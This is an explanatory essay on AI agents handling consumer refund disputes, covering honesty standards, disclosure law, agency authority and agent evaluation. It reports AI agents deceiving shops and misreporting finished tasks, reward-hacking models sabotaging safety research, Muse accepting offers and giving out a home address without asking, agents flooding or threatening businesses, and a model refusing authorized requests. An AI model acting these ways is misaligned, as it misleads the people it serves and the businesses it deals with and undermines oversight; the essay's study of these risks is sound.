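Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document on how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution (January 2026 version) sets a stricter standard of honesty for Claude than Rule 4.1 sets for lawyers. Claude should basically never lie to anyone it deals with, even with a white lie, or create false impressions with technically true statements. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. On a natural reading, Claude may keep the $150 minimum secret but may not say that the customer would refuse anything under $200. The constitution exempts persuasive writing that a user requests, because nobody takes it as Claude's own view, but a shop would take the facts in an email about a broken machine at face value.

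The honesty rule in OpenAI's Model Spec, at least in the 2025 versions, is mostly about the user. By default, the assistant shouldn't mislead the user by making false statements or withholding information that would materially change what the user believes. Lies to a third party fall mainly under other rules, such as those against breaking the law. Those rules forbid the doctored photo and probably "day 29", but it's unclear whether they forbid the $200 bluff.

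The documents are a poor guide to which agent will behave better. Anthropic's is stricter about how the agent treats the other side, but in Andon Labs' tests Opus 5.5 invented a supplier's prices, while GPT-6 Astra didn't lie. A customer who cares about this would learn more from reading the messages the agent has sent.

### False reports to the customer

An agent can mislead its own customer as well as the business, by reporting that the shop has agreed to a refund when the shop has only promised to look into it. A customer who thinks the dispute is over may then miss the deadline for a chargeback and lose the whole claim.

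When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported finding deception in 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses on a sample resembling real ChatGPT traffic, compared with 4.8% for the earlier o3. This included claiming to have completed tasks that the model hadn't done. In a separate test, when OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

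Both models are now old, and few of those conversations would have been disputes with a business. But if a customer received ten reports during a dispute, each with an independent 2.1% chance of being deceptive, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one was deceptive. Deceptive reports are probably more common in hard cases, so the figure would be lower for a simple return and higher for an insurance appeal.

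### Whether an agent that lies for the customer will lie to the customer

Many people would distrust a representative who lies well on their behalf. The argument behind that feeling has three premises:

1. An agent that lies to a shop does so because it will say false things when they help it reach its goal.
2. Deceiving the customer will sometimes help it reach that goal.
3. Nothing confines its dishonesty to people it doesn't represent.

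If all three are true, the agent will sometimes lie to the customer.

The first premise may be wrong, because an agent that writes "day 29" on the customer's orders may have no tendency to lie otherwise. The premise is more plausible when the agent lies without orders, as DoNotPay's bot did.

Whether an agent gains anything by misleading its customer depends on how its maker trained it. One could object to the second premise that the agent's goal is to save the customer money, so it has nothing to gain by misleading them. But if training rewarded the model whenever a user or a second model judged the task complete, a false report of success would have earned the same reward as a real one. The tests with missing images suggest that models learn to produce answers that look finished.

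The best objection to the third premise comes from human advocates. A lawyer may bluff the other side and still give the client an accurate account, and few clients find this strange. But lawyers can lose their licences, and they have years of practice in treating the two relationships differently. A model may or may not have learned a similar division from its training.

Some experimental evidence suggests that instructions may also confine the behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which it inserted security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. When the researchers kept the same code but had the user ask for insecure code for a class, the effect disappeared.

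Anthropic similarly found in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tests during training also tried to sabotage safety research in 12% of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating on the tests was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model kept cheating.

Both experiments changed the model through training. A customer who permits one bluff changes only the instructions for one dispute, so these results give no reason to think the permission would make the agent dishonest afterwards. The results are more worrying for a company that trains its agent by rewarding larger refunds without checking how the agent won them. That training might teach the agent to lie to customers as well as shops.

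Vending-Bench suggests that an agent that avoids one kind of misconduct may still commit another. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected illegal price-fixing about thirty times, yet it lied to suppliers and refused refunds. No published test appears to have compared how accurately agents report to their own customers when they have lied to a business and when they have not.

Catching an agent in a lie to a shop is still evidence that it may also misreport to its customer. Suppose one agent in ten misreports to its customers, 60% of those also lie to shops unprompted, and 20% of the others do. Among 100 agents, six would lie to both and 18 only to shops. A customer who caught their agent lying to a shop should then raise their estimate of the chance that it also misreports to them from 10% to 25%. These figures are invented, but they show how such a lie can be worth acting on without proving that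 the agent misreports to its customer.

### Saying that the caller is an AI

DoNotPay's bot also misled the Comcast employee about whom she was talking to. When she asked for a full name, the bot wrote "My full name is" and gave the customer's. Meta's Muse was less misleading in a call to a Volvo dealership that a Meta employee posted. It said it was calling on his behalf and transcribing the conversation, but Engadget noted that it didn't explicitly say it was an AI. A listener might have guessed that it was, or assumed a human assistant was taking notes.

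An agent that doesn't mention it is an AI, like one that doesn't mention the minimum, leaves the other side to draw its own conclusions. Claiming to be the customer is a false statement, and a serious one if the employee is checking the account holder's identity. Denying being an AI when someone sincerely asks is also a false statement, and Anthropic's constitution forbids it.

The European Union has the clearest rule. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. It should also protect a shop employee who takes a call from a customer's agent, because it isn't limited to systems that businesses use on consumers. It doesn't cover Muse's current calls, which go only to businesses in the United States.

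American laws on disclosing AI mostly cover businesses that use bots on consumers, not agents acting for customers. Utah requires a business's AI to identify itself when a consumer clearly asks, and Maine requires notice when a chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer. California's bot law, in force since 2019, isn't limited to businesses. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone into thinking it's human, but only when the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication and encourage a sale or influence a vote. A customer's agent seeking a refund isn't obviously doing either.

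The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The Act's consent requirement mainly protects homes and mobile phones, so it probably doesn't cover a call to a shop's landline, though a small shop may well answer on a mobile. The commission's rules also require artificial-voice messages to begin by identifying who is responsible for the call, but a caller can do this without disclosing that it is an AI. Muse's remark about transcription may have a separate legal reason, since California and several other states require everyone on a confidential call to consent to a recording.

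Where the law doesn't require an agent to disclose that it is an AI, customers have a financial reason to prefer that it doesn't, because some businesses hang up on AI callers. Suppose a shop stays on the line 60% of the time if the agent discloses that it is an AI and 80% of the time if it doesn't, and every completed call wins $185. Disclosure then costs the customer an average of $37 per call. If an email sent after a hang-up would win the same amount half the time, the cost falls to $18.50.

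An agent may also have fairer reasons not to say it is an AI. Whether the shop owes a refund doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine asks for it, and some customers use an agent because a disability makes phone calls difficult. Employees may also treat an agent worse if they know it is a machine. The study of delegation in the shared-loss game cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as often when dealing with a machine as with another person.

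The employee taking the call may be reading a script, waiting politely or trying to comfort a caller who feels nothing. She needs to know whether she is talking to an AI to decide how to direct her effort. Concealment also tends to fail partway through the call, when the agent can't answer a security question, and the employee may then doubt everything it has said. Agents that hide that they are AIs also give businesses a reason to question every caller with an unusual voice, including human callers.

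The case for disclosure seems stronger, particularly when the dispute depends on the employee believing the customer's account. An agent can make disclosure less of a disadvantage by stating the claim at the same time, as in "I'm an AI assistant calling for a customer about order 4471, and I have the receipt." Writing avoids much of the problem, because an email that the customer has read and approved is the customer's own statement, whoever drafted it. But an agent that answers the shop for weeks under the customer's name, without the customer reading its replies, is much closer to DoNotPay's bot.

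## What the agent can agree to, and who answers for it

Once the agent accepts an offer, the dispute may be over, whereas a customer can still correct a wrong date in an email. The customer's mandate is supposed to keep the agent from accepting a bad offer. For the coffee machine, the mandate rules out store credit and any cash offer below $150.

Those limits describe what the customer allowed, but the software may permit more. An agent with unrestricted access to an email account can accept an offer even if the customer told it not to, and the customer may then be legally bound by that acceptance.

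### A buyer at the door in Toronto

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace sales in late September 2026. He had listed a keyboard for CA$15, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. Without telling Robb, Muse accepted what he called a lowball offer, gave the buyer his home address and arranged an evening pickup. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm. At 9:27 Robb's account sent an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", and at 9:38 the buyer left and gave Robb a negative rating.

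Robb later learned that he had given Muse an "always allow" permission, as the Associated Press reported in *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The permission let Muse send buyers messages based on a template that included a pickup address Robb had entered himself, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* (2026). He had expected Muse to ask him before accepting any offer. Meta said its review found no breach of his privacy settings. On this account, Muse stayed within a permission that was broader than Robb realized.

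Muse made a different mistake with another item, apparently suggesting to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press. Some models made a similar mistake in bargaining experiments by exceeding their budgets. A clearer permission screen might have prevented Muse's first mistake, but preventing the second would take a program that checks every price before a message goes out.

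Meta says Muse asks for approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*. It isn't clear that either safeguard covers a Marketplace chat in which the user is the seller. A refund dispute has a similar gap, because accepting $60 in store credit isn't a purchase. The agent can also reveal a secret, make a demand and accept an offer in the same chat window, so a customer who lets it send messages without approval has in practice let it do all three.

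### Actual and apparent authority

When one person (the representative) acts for another (the principal), the legal question is whether the representative had authority. Under the standard American definition, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, a representative has actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done towards them, that the principal wants them to take the action. This includes actions that the principal's instructions only imply. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* gives the example of someone asked to fix a car's brakes, who doesn't need separate permission to pick up a wrench.

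If Muse had been a human assistant, Robb's template would probably have given it actual authority to send buyers his address, since what he had told the assistant would matter more than what he privately expected. The assistant would have had no actual authority to go $100 below a minimum Robb had stated.

A representative has apparent authority when the other side reasonably believes that the representative may act for the principal, and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. According to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Apparent Agency*, the supposed representative's acts alone can never create this authority. If an assistant tells the shop "I'm authorized to settle this", that alone doesn't bind the customer. If the customer has told the shop "My assistant will sort this out with you", the shop has a much better case, even if the customer privately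 told the assistant to refuse store credit.

These rules don't apply directly to an AI agent. A legal representative has to be a person, who can hold rights and owe duties, and under the common law a program is a tool of whoever uses it. This could leave the customer with less protection than they would have with a human assistant. If a human assistant exceeds their authority, the customer can say "I never agreed to that", because the assistant is a separate person. If the agent is only a tool, its message may count as the customer's own, like a letter the customer typed and posted.

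### What the electronic transactions law says

The main American statute on contracts made by software is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's article *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. A coding agent that answers the shop's emails by itself seems to fit this definition.

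The Act's section on automated transactions, reproduced in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human employee. According to the official comment on the Act, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine. Another section attributes an electronic message to a person if it was that person's act, including one carried out by a program they use as a tool.

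Under the Act, a contract *may* be formed in this way, but ordinary contract law governs the rest, so not every message from an agent is a binding promise. The Act's examples, such as a computer that orders stock when supplies run low, are much simpler than a language model. If that computer orders too much, it has usually followed a rule that someone gave it. An agent that accepts store credit after its user wrote "refuse store credit" has disobeyed an instruction, so it is harder to attribute the acceptance to the user's intention. The drafters foresaw programs that would learn and change their own instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition.

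The Act lets people undo some mistaken transactions, but which ones is disputed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that people can undo transactions made by their agents if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. The Act's wording seems narrower. It covers an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with *someone else's* electronic agent, such as a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 into a shop's ordering system. The official comment leaves mistakes by the electronic agent mostly to the general law of mistake. On that reading, a customer whose own agent accepts the wrong offer can't use this rule to undo the deal.

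There is little sign of a replacement. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* announced work on deed fraud, pets in divorce and several other subjects, but nothing on AI agents. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* introduces a paper by Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman on disputes in which nobody can explain what an agent agreed to or on whose authority. AAA-ICDR arbitrates disputes and would get some of the resulting work, but the problem is real. No court appears to have decided whether a consumer must honour a settlement that their AI agent accepted against instructions.

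### When the business's chatbot gets it wrong

The best-known ruling on an AI system's mistake involves a business's chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page that said the airline didn't give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, and the airline refused.

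In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48. The tribunal awarded the C$650.88 difference, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

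Air Canada also wanted to deduct a $200 coupon it had offered as goodwill. The tribunal refused, because Moffatt said they hadn't accepted the coupon and the airline had no evidence otherwise. An agent that accepted every goodwill offer on Moffatt's behalf could have cost them $200.

The ruling has limited reach. It came from a tribunal, not a court, as Business Law Today acknowledges. It concerned negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. The tribunal didn't decide whether the chatbot could make a contract for Air Canada.

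The chatbot for Robert Brown's home warranty company agreed to pay him $3,000 for a failing air conditioner, according to KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*. The company then refused to pay, and an employee told him that the AI had been running for about a week and was miscommunicating with people. Katie Hass, who runs Utah's consumer protection division, said that a company is responsible for what its representatives say and that a robot can usually be one of them. Brown got his money after KSL contacted the company, so no court had to rule on the promise.

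Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that apparent authority should bind businesses to what their chatbots promise. A business that puts its name on a chat window leads customers to believe what they read there, and it can supervise the chatbot far better than they can. But the customer's belief has to be reasonable. Hinojosa recounts a social media post about a small British business whose customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to raise a discount to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. A customer's agent could do the same persuading for a few cents, but the business may not be bound by a promise that nobody could reasonably believe.

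### Whether the customer answers in the same way

Suppose the customer's agent misreads a blurred photo and tells the shop that the coffee machine failed on day 29. The shop refunds $300 and later discovers that the machine failed on day 40. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada could not call its chatbot a separate legal entity. That part of the ruling applies easily here, so the customer can't call Claude or Muse one either.

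The rest of the tribunal's reasoning is harder to apply to a customer's agent. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was a service provider dealing with a consumer, and a consumer may not owe a shop the same duty. Relying on the agent is also less reasonable when the shop has records that contradict it. But the shop has no record of the day a machine broke, so it could reasonably rely on the date the agent gives.

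The customer probably hasn't committed fraud, because they didn't know the date was wrong. But if they let the agent send claims they never read, the shop could call that careless. The shop may not even need to prove carelessness to ask for the $300 back, since it paid under a 30-day policy that didn't cover the machine.

Hinojosa's argument about who can best prevent the harm also leads to a different conclusion here. The customer can read the email before it goes out, which the shop can't do. But the customer didn't train the model and can't inspect it, so some of the responsibility seems to belong to the agent's maker. The shop can still pursue the customer first and leave the customer to recover the money from the maker.

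*Moffatt* is much less relevant when an agent gives up a claim. The harm in that case comes from an agreement, so the outcome depends on the legal rules on authority and mistake.

### Sixty dollars "in full settlement"

Suppose the shop writes, "We can offer $60 in store credit in full settlement", and the agent replies, "Accepted, thank you." The customer, who had told the agent to refuse store credit, finds out the next morning.

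The customer would first argue that they never agreed. If a court applies the rules for human representatives, the agent had no actual authority, because the mandate forbade the deal. It also had no apparent authority if the shop relied only on the agent's own words. The customer could also argue that the acceptance was a mistake and the shop should have known it. This argument is much stronger if the agent had written a week earlier that the customer wouldn't take store credit. The agent could therefore protect the customer by disclosing that restriction, but disclosing the $150 minimum would only weaken the customer's bargaining position.

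The shop would answer that the agent can't have exceeded its authority, because software has no authority in the first place. The acceptance came from the customer's email address, and the shop could not see the customer's private instructions to the agent. If people could cancel any deal by blaming their software, no business could safely settle with an agent. The shop might also say that the customer chose to let the agent write unsupervised and is better placed than the shop to bear the consequences.

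The customer's response to the settlement may decide whether it binds them. The textbook chapter *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* explains that a principal who approves a deal afterwards is bound by it, even if the representative had no authority to make it. This rule is called ratification, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) suggests that it could bind companies to contracts their AI agents negotiate. A customer who knows about the settlement and spends the credit on coffee beans has probably approved it. A customer who objects at once and returns the unused credit has a far better case, because the shop has lost only a few minutes.

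Even a binding settlement with the shop wouldn't normally cancel the manufacturer's warranty, unless it also released the manufacturer. A chargeback would be harder, because the shop could send the bank the acceptance. Neither side is likely to go to court over so little. In practice the shop decides whether to reopen the case, since it still has the money.

The customer might then ask the agent's maker to cover the loss. Makers' terms of service commonly make users responsible for transactions with other businesses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The maker could also point to its warnings. Meta, for example, warns that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times. If the customer had clicked "always allow", the maker would say the customer had authorized the message.

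The customer could reply that the terms are unconscionable, meaning too one-sided for a court to enforce. The Forum mentions this as a possible weakness of terms that put all the responsibility on the user. If the maker had advertised that its agent always asks before settling, the customer could also complain of deceptive advertising, which is what the Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay of.

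The customer would also have to show how much they lost. An even split of the bargaining range would have given them $185 in cash, at least $125 more than the credit was worth, but they would need evidence that the shop would have paid more.

Many terms of service also limit how much a company can owe a user. If the limit is six months of fees, a user paying $20 a month could recover at most $120. That would nearly cover the coffee machine but only a small part of a $2,000 loss on a hospital bill. A user of a free agent would get nothing. If the same fault cost 10,000 customers $90 each, the total would be $900,000, enough to interest a lawyer in a class action. Whether customers could bring one may depend on whether the terms require private arbitration.

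### Ways to limit and prove authority

It is easier to stop a bad acceptance than to undo it. The main technical methods protect against different mistakes:

| Method | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Customer approves each settlement | An agent closing the case alone | Approval out of habit, or a permission that is too broad |
| Program checks each offer against the minimum | A cash settlement below $150, whichever model runs the agent | Bad terms that aren't numbers, such as giving up other claims |
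| Spending limit or one-time card | Large or repeated charges | Accepting too little |
| Signed mandate | Forged permission and later changes to it | Whether the customer understood what they signed |
| Identity check on the agent | An impostor posing as the customer's agent | Whether the customer allowed this settlement |

Approval protects the customer best if the agent asks for it rarely. If reading and approving a message takes a minute, 20 messages cost $6.67 of the customer's time at $20 an hour, and the customer will probably stop reading carefully before the twentieth. Approving only the settlement costs about 33 cents. But settlements are hard for software to recognize. A filter for "accept" or "full settlement" would miss "That works, thanks", a click on a button marked "Claim your credit", or a "yes" on the phone. A safer design prevents the agent from replying to an offer until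 the customer approves.

Current payment tools mainly protect outgoing payments. Muse uses a new card for each transaction, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* (2026), and Meta says this hides the customer's real card details. A dishonest shop therefore can't charge the same card again. But single-use cards wouldn't stop Muse from selling Robb's belongings for too little or accepting store credit to settle a dispute.

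A signed mandate is a digitally signed record meant to show a business what the agent may do. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the record. Agent-payment protocols, such as one from Google, can use these records to show a shop what a user has authorized. The Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols of this kind as communicating the limits of an agent's authority to make a purchase.

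Refunds would need a different kind of mandate. A buyer can safely show a shop permission to spend up to $300 on a particular machine at a listed price, but a customer who shows it a mandate to accept $150 reveals the lowest refund they would take. The signed document could instead say, "This agent may discuss order 4471. Only the customer can accept a settlement." That reveals nothing useful about price and makes it hard for the shop to claim it reasonably believed the agent could settle. A customer can get much of the same protection today by putting those two sentences in the first email, though a signature would add proof that the customer wrote them.

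Checking the agent's identity solves a narrower problem. It could stop a fraudster from posing as someone's assistant, or let a shop see which company runs the agent writing to it. But it wouldn't have helped in Toronto, where Muse really was acting for Robb. Robb suggested labelling automatic replies "Sent By Muse", according to SMARTmania. With that label, the buyer would at least have known that no person had confirmed Robb was home.

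If a dispute follows, both sides will need a record of what the customer allowed. That can be hard to reconstruct because the customer's consent is spread across settings, permissions and the agent's later actions, as Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* points out. Robb first said that he hadn't approved the sharing of his address, but after going through the logs with Meta's team, he added that he had chosen "Allow Always". That correction helped Meta, which held the logs. A customer whose agent runs on its maker's computers should keep their own copy of the mandate, the permission settings and the messages, since the maker may be the other side in the next dispute.

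## How to decide which agent to trust

Trusting a representative means leaving something important to their judgement, knowing that they could fail or cheat. People do this because they can't look after everything themselves. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier gives the example of her stamp collection, which she can't guard at all times and must sometimes leave with someone else. Similarly, a customer who can't spend the afternoon on hold with the coffee-machine shop may need to leave the matter to an agent.

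### Trust and reliance

Baier distinguished trust from reliance by saying that a representative can betray someone who trusted them, but can only disappoint someone who merely relied on them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an alarm clock that breaks doesn't betray its owner. People can also rely on each other without trust. Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk, but he didn't walk for their sake, so he wouldn't have betrayed them by skipping it. Baier's later lecture *Trust* adds that trusting someone includes believing in their goodwill as well as their competence.

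The political scientist Russell Hardin's definition of trust doesn't require goodwill. In his definition, quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, one person trusts another because the other values their relationship and so has a selfish reason to take the first person's interests seriously. Hardin called this encapsulated interest. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures under the title *A Question of Trust*, was more concerned with whether the other party deserves trust than with why people feel it. She argued that more trust isn't good in itself, and that people should trust those who are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, and not others.

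Baier's account is the hardest to apply to a coding agent, because nobody has shown that a language model feels goodwill towards its user, however warmly it writes. Similarly, Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School says in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that guilt and shame help stop a human assistant from passing on secrets, and that an agent has neither.

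Hardin's account fits the company behind the agent much better. A company that earns $20 a month from a subscriber has its own reason to keep that subscriber satisfied. But this only gives it a reason to prevent failures the subscriber can notice. The company might lose a subscriber if its agent leaks a medical letter, but probably not if the agent settles too early.

O'Neill's approach is the most useful for choosing an agent because it requires evidence about the agent and its maker and doesn't depend on whether software can betray anyone. It also doesn't require the customer to trust the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who monitor and constrain a representative may rely on them but don't trust them. A customer who approves every message is monitoring and constraining the agent in this way, and relying on it without trusting it is often enough for a refund.

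### Comparing three agents

A customer can compare agents by what each would leave them with on average:

net value = chance of success × sum × (1 − fee share) − fixed cost − chance of serious harm × its cost

The sum is what the business pays if the agent succeeds. The fixed cost is whatever the customer pays win or lose, such as part of a subscription. Serious harm means something worse than losing the dispute, for example a payment to a fraudster. Suppose such a harm would cost the coffee-machine customer $500, and three agents are available:

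| Agent | Chance of success | Sum | Fee share | Fixed cost | Chance of serious harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | $200 | None | $5 | 2% | $125 |
| B | 75% | $205 | 30% | None | 2% | $98 |
| C | 80% | $210 | None | $5 | 10% | $113 |

Agent C wins most often and gets the most when it wins, so it would top any ranking based on refunds alone. It averages $168 per dispute, compared with $140 for A. But C has a 10% chance of losing $500, which costs $50 on average, while A's 2% chance costs only $10. After these losses, A is $12 ahead. B is as safe as A and wins $154 on average, but its fee takes $46 of that. It would beat A only if the fee were below about 9%.

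The customer can change this ranking by reducing the cost of serious harm. C would be the best choice if that cost were below $350. The simplest way to reduce it is to give the agent a folder with the invoice and the return policy instead of the whole inbox. If C could then do at most $100 of harm, its net value would be $153, compared with $133 for A.

Because the formula uses averages, someone who can't afford to lose $500 should give the harm more weight. The formula also leaves out harm to other people, such as an employee who has to answer a hundred emails from an agent.

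### What the customer can find out

The customer can find the fee and the fixed cost in the maker's price list. The most expensive option in KIOS's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) is the $100 subscription that includes OpenAI's Dots. If there is a success fee, the customer should check what it is a percentage of, since a maker could count store credit as money recovered. The customer can also look up how much an entitlement is worth, because the warranty or policy sets the amount, but can only guess how much a concession will be.

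How much serious harm an agent can cause depends largely on what it can access. Bob Lindsey, a retiree in Houston, gave Muse access to his inbox, and it found that shirts he had bought for about $70 were now on sale. The shop refused to match the price. Muse suggested wording for a one-time courtesy exception, Lindsey used it himself, and the shop refunded $54.11. He told KIOS that he would never have thought of asking. But Muse needed access to his inbox to find two emails about shirts. If an inbox leak would cost its owner $5,000, a 1% chance of a leak is an expected loss of $50, which would offset most of the refund.

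The customer may also have to bear losses the agent causes. Attorney Douglas Wood told CBS News that if an agent overspends on a card, the card issuer will argue that the customer authorized it. He believes federal law would then give the customer no protection.

The chances of success and of harm are the hardest to find out. Experts don't agree even roughly on the chance of harm. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity specialist, told CBS News that he wouldn't give any commercial agent his email or bank details. Matt Fredrikson, who founded an AI security company, gives his agents a fair amount of freedom but monitors them with his company's tools. Neither gave a figure, and a customer would need fairly precise estimates, because A's $12 lead over C disappears if A's real success rate is 64% instead of 70%.

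### Why personal experience is too little

It seems natural to try two agents and keep the better one. Suppose one succeeds in 60% of disputes and the other in 75%, which is a large difference. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the number of disputes each agent must handle is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

or about 150. A customer with ten disputes a year, split evenly between the agents, would need 30 years, and the makers would have replaced both models many times by then. If the customer stops after five disputes with each, there is a 43% chance that the worse agent has done at least as well as the better one. Telling 64% from 70% would take about 960 disputes per agent.

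Rare harms are even easier to miss. An agent that causes serious harm in 10% of disputes has a 35% chance of handling ten without causing any, and its user will probably become less careful after each one that goes well.

One serious fault can still be enough to reject an agent. A customer who finds that the agent made up a power cut in a message it sent doesn't need to see another 149 disputes before deciding. Experience is much better for finding out whether an agent lies or ignores instructions than for telling a good bargainer from a mediocre one.

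Businesses can solve this problem because they handle so many cases. According to G2, a software review company, one business buyer ran two agents side by side on 1% of its traffic for three to six months before choosing. Customers could do something similar by pooling their results, since 150 people with one dispute each provide as many cases as one person with 150. The record would need to include disputes that people abandoned, and it would have to separate easy claims from hard ones. Otherwise the worse agent can look better:

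| | Simple returns won | Bargaining cases won | Share of simple returns | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 90% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Second agent | 85% | 30% | 80% | 74% |

The second agent is worse at both kinds of dispute but has an overall success rate 24 points higher, because its users bring it easier claims.

Agent makers already hold most of the data an audit would need. An auditor could draw a random sample of disputes from a maker's logs, including unfinished ones, and check whether the money arrived. Consumer Reports has argued that customers would benefit if dealings between agents and businesses were traceable and auditable. CarEdge's count of its car negotiations is a partial example, but the company compiled it itself. No maker of refund agents appears to have published an independent audit.

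### Independent tests so far

Unlike pooled records, independent tests can compare every agent on the same cases. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) argued that benchmarks had paid too little attention to consumer uses of AI. Several consumer tests have appeared since, but more of them cover shopping than refunds.

The payments company Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. They succeeded about 57% of the time, according to *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026). The simulated shoppers volunteered only some of their requirements, so the agents had to ask good questions, as a refund agent must when a customer says only "get my money back". Agents using Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse came first with 82%, and the best OpenAI agent came sixth with 64%.

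Roberts says each agent made 15 shopping trips, but no whole number of successes out of 15 gives 82%, so Visa presumably ran more trips or gave partial credit. If each agent made only 15, two equally good agents would differ by 18 points or more about a quarter of the time. Visa also has a stake in the subject, because it is building tools for agents to make payments.

A second test put OpenAI's agent, Dot, ahead of Meta's, Muse. The advertising agency Dentsu gave both agents a credit card around Black Friday, and they placed 22 orders between them. Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* reports that Claude graded Dot B+ and Muse B−. The two tests used different tasks, and perhaps different OpenAI models, so their results could both be right. Neither is strong evidence about refunds. However, one retailer blocked all 158 of the agents' requests, which is relevant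 to any dispute. For a customer in a dispute with that retailer, whether an agent can get through matters more than its grade.

The test closest to a refund dispute is the simulated train claim in Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026). All six agents failed to get the refund, so they would tie in a ranking by refunds, but they differed a great deal in the trouble they caused. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of a member of Parliament, while Opus 5.5 sent eight in twelve weeks. Fable 5.1, Gemini and Muse threatened court proceedings.

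By the formula above, Opus did the least badly, because its success term was zero, like every other model's, and its harm term was probably the smallest. But each model was run only once, which is weak evidence for choosing Opus. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет* (2026) reports that the system kept prompting agents to continue after they had finished a round of work, which may have made them more persistent than they would be in ordinary use. Vals has published the simulation code, so another tester could run each model a hundred times and add disputes that an agent can win.

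In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini's loyalty to its user for Stanford's part of the Loyal Agents project. The model received a contract listing its duties and a file of the user's limits, then faced 40 consumer scenarios. An AI judge passed it on 33. Some of the failures came from excessive caution, as the model declined requests the user had authorized. Only two scenarios tested whether payment from a seller swayed the model, and it passed both. Because GPT-4o-mini was a stand-in for a commercial agent, and Greenwood hasn't measured how much the judge's verdicts vary from run to run, the tests are more useful as a method for evaluating agents than as a guide to which one to buy.

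Greenwood also surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None of the four companies accepted a duty of loyalty, and paying for a better plan generally didn't change that. A company that builds a refund agent on one of these models could still promise loyalty in its own terms, and a customer can check whether it has.

### What Consumer Reports learned about supervision

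An agent's safety also depends on how well its user supervises it. Consumer Reports worked with graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University on an agent that would call customer service. According to Consumer Reports' *Students at Carnegie Mellon University Enhance AI Interactions Through User Trust*, the students used a "Wizard of Oz" method, in which researchers simulate a system that participants believe is real. The trials therefore show how people respond to such an agent but don't measure how well it negotiates.

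In the first round, five people phoned a pretend Xfinity representative while receiving tips by text, and all five found the messages overwhelming. In the second, a simulated agent called on behalf of ten people about a problem with replacing a television. It sometimes made deliberate mistakes, which they could correct by text or by taking over the call. Six of the ten liked the idea of the agent, but only five noticed its errors. With a sample this small, the true share of people who would notice could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%, and even at 80%, many mistakes would go uncorrected.

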